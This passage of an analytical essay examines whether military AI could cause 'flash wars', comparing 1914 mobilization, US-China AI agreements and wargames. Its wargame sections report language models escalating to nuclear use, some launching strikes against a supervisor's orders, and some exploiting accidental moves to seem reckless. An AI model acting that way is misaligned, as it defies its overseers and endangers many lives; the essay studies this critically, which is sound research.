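In the flash-crash model, the outcome depends on *r*, the average number of further shots each shot sets off. If *r* is 0.5, one mistaken shot leads to an average of two shots in all, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2. If *r* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *r* is above 1, the firing tends to grow until the boats run out of ammunition or targets. With *r* at 1.2 and two seconds between rounds, the boats fire about 225 shots in forty seconds on average. If their software shares its alarms with missile batteries on shore, the batteries may start firing too before the duty officers have finished reading the first message.

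That calculation depends on the rules for returning fire and on how many weapons share an alarm, not on what either government wants or fears. Slowing the boats down does not change *r*. With two minutes between rounds, they would fire the same 225 shots over forty minutes, and the delay would help only if an officer used it to stop them.

The models therefore disagree about which precautions would work.

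| Change to the case | Railway model | Flash-crash model |
|---|---|---|
| Human crews replace the software on the boats | Little difference, since the clash was already small | The exchange probably stays small |
| A built-in limit on how many weapons may respond | Little difference | The exchange stops at the limit |
| B's missiles are always dispersed and hard to find | A loses its main reason to attack | Little difference to the exchange |
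| The leaders have a direct telephone line | They have about a day and a half in which to use it | The line is useful only after the shooting |

The flash-crash model also stops short of a war. When the boats run out of ammunition, both governments have lost some equipment and perhaps a few people on shore, and they still have to decide what to do. Somebody would have to choose a larger war unless many more weapons had permission to fire, including weapons that could reach cities and military bases.

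The two models can also apply one after the other, which seems more dangerous than either alone. Suppose the exchange at sea destroys B's coastal radars. Gavin warns that leaders who can no longer see a battlefield may assume the worst. B's ministers would then be deciding about their missiles without a clear view of A's forces, and A's ministers would know it. The machines would have started the crisis in under a minute, and leaders' fear of waiting could turn it into a war over the next two days.

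### Reasons to doubt machine-speed war

People have long expected machine-speed war. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, jokes that it "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". He thinks AI succeeds in business because companies have plentiful data and agree on what they want. Both are scarce in war, because wars are rare and differ from one another, the enemy hides or falsifies information, and officials on the same side quarrel over the aims.

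His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s that critics called Star Wars. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels and published his reasons in 1985. He argued that the software would have to recognize enemy missiles and decoys whose features nobody could know before the battle, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Military software normally becomes reliable because programmers fix it while it is in use, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

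Lindsay also notices a contradiction in the idea of hyperwar. Machine learning works best when what it has learned about changes slowly, so if AI makes war faster and more changeable, it undermines one of the conditions it needs to work well.

Some of this has dated. Lindsay's list of tasks that suit machine learning, which he takes from a 2017 article, excludes those that need long chains of reasoning or common sense, and language models now handle both much better. The use of AI against Iran also shows that it can be useful in war before the problem of data is solved. But better models do not make up for the lack of data on wars that have never happened.

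A stronger reply is that a flash war requires only that two armed forces deploy software and let it fire, whether or not the software is good. Parnas's objections are reasons to expect accidents if that happens. They would prevent a flash war only if governments heeded them and kept the systems out of service, and Lindsay himself points out that defence contractors and military services have reasons to oversell what AI can do.

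He expects automation to go furthest in the most bureaucratic military work, such as logistics and administration. Railway mobilization was work of that kind, so his argument also implies, though he does not say so, that AI may be better suited to planning an army's movement than to fighting. A planning system could make mobilization less rigid than it was in 1914. Moltke said that a new deployment took a year to prepare. If software could plan one overnight, a leader in the Kaiser's position could change direction, but he might also find it easier to start mobilizing.

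Horowitz questions the first-move advantage, which strongly affects how frightened a government has to be before it attacks. He thinks it would be very difficult to use AI to find the mobile missile launchers and submarines that nuclear states rely on for retaliation, though this is a common fear. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Small underwater drones sent to look for submarines have limited power and can barely communicate. If these forces stay hidden, AI gives a nuclear state little to gain from striking first.

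Leaders may believe otherwise, and Horowitz's own theory explains why. He suggests that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. He expects the first period to be the most dangerous. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and they shot some down. Too little trust can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles that already worked, and their armies probably fought less well as a result.

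Van Evera argues that the generals of 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking. They fit the period of too much trust, and four years of war corrected them. Horowitz hopes that training and experience will teach officers the limits of AI with less bloodshed. He admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI with nuclear weapons, so his optimism and other people's alarm both rest mostly on theory.

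Political systems may also make a difference. An autocrat who fears a coup has a reason to prefer obedient machines to officers who might disobey, but also a reason to dislike any machine that could act without permission. It is hard to say in advance which reason will matter more.

AI Frontiers argues more narrowly that no government will let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. There is no data from real nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy could try to trick it. Leaders are also unlikely to give up the most important decision they could ever make. In China that authority belongs to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about making nuclear decisions. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces need AI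 less to find them than to find targets in a conventional war.

"No government" is too strong, since Soviet leaders built Perimeter, a machine that could pass on launch authority, though it left the last step to an officer. The larger difficulty is that a person can keep the decision and still follow the machine. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people monitored instruments, and some of the people had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it, because they missed events that it failed to flag and sometimes followed its advice when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it. A president in a nuclear crisis would be more careful than a volunteer in a laboratory, but would have less time and fewer ways to check.

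AI Frontiers largely accepts this danger. It argues that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to decide. Its example of miscalculation is 1914, when it says the belief that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker helped drive a "quick march to war", although the march was slow for most of July. This is a short version of Van Evera's argument, and Lieber's doubts about German optimism apply to it too.

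AI Frontiers' comparison with the naval race before 1914 is more useful. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain launched 29 large warships and Germany 17, but Germany could still threaten the British fleet. AI Frontiers argues that governments now see AI differently, believing that a country that falls behind may never catch up. A government that believes this has the same motive for preventive war as the German generals who worried about Russia's unfinished railways, and slower weapons would not remove that motive.

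AI Frontiers presents hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, as the greatest threat to decision time. It estimates that they could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That may be too pessimistic for the largest powers, because their satellites can detect the heat of the launch rocket, whatever path the weapon takes afterwards. States without such satellites have more to fear. In either case, the time pressure comes from a missile that someone has decided to launch, or from a false report of one, rather than from software on both sides reacting to each other.

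### Institutions for a crisis, then and now

Gavin is struck by how "under-institutionalized" Europe was in 1914. Armies could move much faster than before, but governments had not become better at sharing information or thinking it over. He imagines the leaders of 1914 with something like the United Nations for talking to opponents, NATO for coordinating with allies, and a national security council where each country's civilians and soldiers could compare plans. He thinks these institutions might have kept the underlying quarrels from turning into a great-power war, even if they might not have settled them.

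The outbreak of war in 1914 is weak support for the argument that opponents need a place to talk. The powers' ambassadors had met in London in 1912 and 1913 to settle disputes from the Balkan Wars. Grey proposed a similar conference on 26 July 1914, and Germany turned it down. Serbia offered to refer part of its dispute with Austria-Hungary to the international court at The Hague. Europe had fewer institutions than it has now, but the governments that mattered most did not want to use the ones they had.

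Gavin's point about civilians and soldiers is much stronger. Germany could have set up a council to review war plans without any foreign government's agreement, and this would have given Bethmann a chance to learn about the planned attack on Liège years before he had to decide on mobilization.

In late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China took a step towards the kind of institution Gavin had in mind. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal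 Relationship with China* (2026), commits to the same dialogue and channel but calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

These written commitments lack detail. The passages on AI do not define an incident or name the officials who would answer a call, and the military memorandum was still only a promise. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on regular working contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Shortly before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans to use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

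The November statement about human control has a weaker basis. At the September summit, Xi had urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human control of military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his remarks but cites no written text of the agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

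Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower and easier to keep, since AI Frontiers is probably right that neither leader had ever considered giving up that control.

Bessent gave two versions of the new one. The broader version would involve people in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, and neither navy is likely to give those up. In the narrower version, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Every government in 1914 met that standard, because a monarch or minister approved each mobilization. The patrol boats in the island case would probably meet it too, since one boat returning fire is not a major operation.

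The incident channel would be more useful there. Once the shooting had stopped, A could call B and explain that a flare had fooled its software. B would have to decide whether to believe A, and Horowitz notes that it is hard to show that a software failure was an accident. Under his proposed incidents agreement, B would at least know what kind of boat it was dealing with before A called.

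## What wargames and model simulations show about speed and escalation

No two automated navies have fought over an island, so evidence about how such a fight would go comes mostly from wargames. Players act as leaders or commanders in an invented crisis and choose their moves, and an umpire tells them what happens next. Most players have been officials, officers and researchers, but in the past three years researchers have also used language models as players.

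AI could make a crisis worse in several ways, and most of them have little to do with speed, although people often cite these games as proof that AI will make crises move too fast to control. Machines may react to each other before anyone can step in. They may also recommend more force than a human adviser would, or make moves that the other side misreads, and people may trust them more than they should. If a model recommends a nuclear strike after an hour of processing, the problem is its advice, and a slower model would be no safer.

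### Faster interaction

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, ran the best-known early game and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). People played China, the United States and American allies in a future conflict in East Asia, in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. One of the main findings was that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

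The effect of speed is hard to find in a move-by-move account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank. Japan and the United States held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a mass missile attack, and the allied fleets withdrew.

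People would have had time to think about most of these decisions. The foundation attributes much of the escalation to the machine's odd blockade, which people did not understand, and to the belief that destroying uncrewed craft carried little risk. Speed may still have mattered within some moves, as RAND argues, but this was one game with one set of players.

RAND also noticed that players switched their weapons to more autonomous settings to show resolve. Russia's partial mobilization in 1914 similarly served two purposes, warning Austria-Hungary and bringing the Russian army closer to fighting. Unlike a call-up, a change in software settings sends no signal unless someone announces it.

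Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run a game that tests whether people would hand control to AI. The journalist Joshua Keating took part in late 2025 and described it for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). Players act as senior Chinese military leaders during a standoff near Taiwan. A naval commander asks them for permission to switch on an AI system that can coordinate the fleet's defences and return fire. The system has been right 95 per cent of the time in tests but has never been used in combat. Keating's team agreed to use it, on condition that a person approved every shot.

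In the game's script, the system malfunctioned anyway a few days later and killed American personnel. American politicians demanded retaliation, the US Navy began patrols with Taiwan's, and the two countries came close to war. Every group that played kept the rule about human approval, even as the crisis worsened.

The malfunction was scripted, so the game cannot show how likely one is. Players did resist the pressure to automate that worries Scharre, but they were in a conference room, where being slow put them in no real danger. The dangerous part of the crisis also took days. The accident left both governments with a decision to make, as the patrol boat clash did in the island example.

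An older game of Schneider's has had far more players. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, groups that included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers had played it 115 times. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* says the game was meant to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability. Schneider and two colleagues reported in 2023 that players who feared a cyberattack on their own nuclear command system did not rush to launch, although some delegated or automated the power to do so. Players who could attack the other side's system, by contrast, became overconfident and attacked more aggressively.

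This is a problem for at least the simplest form of the theory that fear of moving second starts wars. The overconfident players are more like the German officers who hoped to beat France in six weeks than the Russian ministers who feared being late. However, the game was about cyber weapons, not AI.

### More aggressive advice

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries, with eight countries in each game and fourteen turns that each represented a day. All five models tended to escalate, though peaceful moves were still more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. The most erratic and aggressive model was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, which companies use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm.

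Those models are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study that got similar results from twelve newer models, including OpenAI's o1. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Neither study put the models under time pressure.

In one early game, however, GPT-4 was more cautious than the human players. In December 2023, George Mason University gave the same Taiwan crisis to a team of people and to GPT-4, each playing a committee of senior American officials. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that the people threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 preferred diplomacy and tried to limit the confrontation. The players representing China backed down against the human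 team, but against GPT-4 they attacked two Taiwanese island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, to prepare for an invasion.

So cautious advice can also lead to war if an opponent takes it as a sign that resistance will be weak. Something like this happened in July 1914, when Britain's reluctance to commit itself let Bethmann hope that Britain would stay out. The evidence from the game is thin because there was only one run, the "Chinese" players were Americans who had heard some of the human team's discussions, and GPT-4 sometimes ignored questions.

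*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is newer and the most widely reported study. In each game, Payne, of King's College London, had two models play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Three models played against one another and against copies of themselves, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

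In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, the kind that would destroy a country. Eight of the available actions were concessions of some sort, but no model chose one. When models de-escalated, they did so by using less violence.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic attack | Record against other models without a deadline | Record with a deadline |
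|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |

These rates may depend as much on the game as on the models. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results when they put AI players into a border dispute. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that the two sides at first found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models started a nuclear war only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

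League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list. They admit they do not know which difference mattered. They want to run one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately, which would take few resources and probably answer the question.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test that also included GPT-5.2, gives lower figures too. It put 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 8 per cent of the time (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which most often chose actual nuclear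 use, did so only 1.9 per cent of the time.

Part of the gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent comes from the number of choices in each of Payne's games. The games lasted about sixteen turns on average, and two players made a choice on each turn. If every choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap could come from the goals, from an opponent who hits back, or from the models themselves.

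The benchmark also shows how unstable these answers are. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, with the options reordered each time, it gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight models were most willing to choose nuclear options when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. It is hard to call such a changeable tendency a strategy. The questions were multiple choice and no opponent responded, so the benchmark cannot show how a crisis would develop. Neither it nor Payne's study covers the models released in the autumn of 2026.

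Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises with wargames, suspect that the cause is the text the models were trained on. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy, by Schelling, Jervis and others, are mostly about threats and resolve. Far fewer writers have explained how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

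If they are right, the models' behaviour is poor evidence for any theory of how wars begin. Payne found that the models' arguments were much as Schelling and Jervis would expect, and takes this as support for the theories. But the models were probably trained on those theories, which drew partly on the story of 1914. League and Dawson found a cruder version of the problem when they ran Napoleonic wargames with AI players. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that replayed the July crisis might start the First World War simply because the war is in its training data.

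### Deadlines

One result in Payne's study looks like evidence about time pressure. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost to every other model, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of those games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won most of the time. In one game it held back for eighteen turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth, just before the end.

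With the deadline, a side that was losing had nothing to gain by waiting, because it would soon have lost for good. This preventive motive is the closest any of these simulations comes to Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. The deadline did not make the model think faster, and more time to think would not have removed the motive in either case.

Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have caused part of the change. In other games, about a rising power and a declining one, the models were told in their instructions that the opportunity might not come again, so their references to acting before it was too late are unsurprising.

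One scenario was about the fear of a first strike, as in Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar. Within a few turns, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, the only time any model did so. Claude, facing Gemini in the same scenario, reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and drew back. Two games are too few to generalize from, but they suggest that the same fear can lead to different decisions, as it did among the ministers of 1914.

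### Misplaced trust

All these model games leave out the person who would receive the model's advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), the full paper on Rivera's study, warns that officials might come to carry out a model's proposals with hardly any thought, which would put the model in charge without anyone having decided to do so.

How likely this is depends partly on who the officials are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy at West Point judged AI more accurately than the general public did and were less inclined to trust it too much. Training seems to help. But stopping some people from trusting a machine too much does not necessarily stop others from trusting it too little, and neither would help if senior commanders had adopted a bad system.

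A direct test would give the same crisis to many human teams, some with an AI adviser and some without. None of the games described here did this. The nearest evidence comes from the debriefing after the George Mason game, where the human players said they would have considered, and often adopted, some of GPT-4's ideas if they had seen them during play. The ideas were mostly sensible, such as plans for evacuating civilians. Nobody asked the players to reject bad ideas, so the debriefing doesn't show whether they would have done so as readily, which matters more.

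Keating mentions that the top American general in South Korea already consults ChatGPT regularly about command decisions. In Hirsh (2025), *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, as far as his organization can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command.

A president who received confident advice from a machine and had no second opinion would be in much the same position as the Kaiser on 1 August 1914. Moltke told him that the army could not turn east, and he had to accept this because nobody in the room could check the railway timetables.

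### Misread signals

The best-designed human experiment, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, tested how people act when they do not know how much their rival relies on AI. Researchers at the Washington think tank ran two games in early 2023 with 29 people who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a nuclear power whose ally was under attack from another nuclear power. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, one that received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and one for which those capabilities were unknown. Everything else was the same for both groups, including the rival's moves, which the researchers had written in advance so that the crisis kept getting worse.

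For most of the game, both groups mixed diplomacy with economic and military pressure and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Their responses differed in the last round, after the rival had launched large conventional strikes. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited attacks and tried to leave the rival a way out, while those who did not know hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons.

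With 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in the earlier rounds, so the lack of a difference there is weak evidence that there was no effect. No AI took part, so the experiment tested what people believe about a rival's AI and cannot show how AI systems would act against each other. The CSIS finding is still useful to governments, because ignorance of the other side's software made experienced people more aggressive, and states can try to reduce that ignorance before a crisis.

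In discussions during play, some players wanted to attack the rival's decision-making systems to slow the crisis down and give people time to think. Others worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its algorithms with old information and make their advice even worse.

Payne's games also included another kind of misread signal. The software occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one and notified only that model. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of games. The opponent saw an attack and could not tell that it was an accident. Some models then exploited the confusion, because looking reckless might frighten the other side. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up could face the same problem, since a government may sometimes prefer to leave its accident unexplained.

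AI could worsen a crisis in several ways, and misreading another government's intentions is the one with the clearest precedents in 1914. German intelligence saw Russia's early preparations and had to guess what they were for. Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, misunderstood Grey, the British foreign secretary, which briefly held up the invasion of Luxembourg. Both mistakes happened when governments communicated by telegraph, far more slowly than AI systems would.

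### Games without consequences

The Tsar hesitated on 30 July 1914 because he was thinking of the men he would be sending to die. Nobody in a wargame has that reason to hesitate, because no one will die. League and Dawson also note that games push people towards action in a way that real crises do not. Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. That may be right, but human players in a wargame lack most of that fear too.

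Running a game many times does not solve this. A thousand runs will measure very precisely what one model does in one game, but with no nuclear wars to compare the results against, nobody can tell how closely they match what leaders would do. Panda and Reddie therefore think that games between models are useful for studying models and nearly useless for studying human crises. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no wargame using language models should influence policy until someone has made an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. Matlin worries partly that a model may act as umpire as well as player, determining both what a country attempts and whether the attempt works. If that model tends to produce dramatic outcomes, its rulings as umpire could start a war that none of the players chose.

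### AI in the wars of 2025 and 2026

The record of real operations shows fairly consistently that AI has made it faster to find and choose targets. Keating reports that the American Maven system has passed dozens of possible Russian targets a day to Ukraine, whose own forces use software to share out artillery fire. Israel used a system called Lavender to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza, and by some accounts it was wrong about one time in ten. American forces used AI in Venezuela and then, on a much larger scale, in Iran.

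These systems are fast but not reliable. An American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 175 people, most of them children. When Keating wrote, it was unclear whether AI had helped choose the target. In a war between the United States and China, a mistake of this size could push both governments to escalate, even if a person had approved the strike.

There is no comparable evidence that AI has sped up political decisions to use force. Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States attacked Iran, because their leaders chose to. The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the most relevant case, since both have nuclear weapons and, according to Keating, both used AI-assisted weapons and spread AI-generated falsehoods. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April. India took fifteen days to respond with missile strikes, and the two countries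 agreed to a ceasefire three days after that. False reports made the fighting harder to follow and encouraged both sides to be more aggressive, but the two governments still made the decisions.

Faster targeting could still leave an opponent with less time. Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute, gave Keating the example of an American attack on a Chinese target with a conventional long-range missile. If the launch failed, an AI system might reassign the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That would be efficient, but it could leave China with seconds rather than minutes to work out whether it was under nuclear attack. China would face this time pressure even if an American president had spent weeks deciding on the strike.

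No one has publicly identified a war that began because autonomous systems reacted to one another. Armed forces with advanced AI have so far used it mostly against much weaker opponents or, in Ukraine's case, against a larger enemy in a war that had already started. Two heavily automated forces have not yet faced each other in a serious crisis, so the absence of a flash war is only mildly reassuring.
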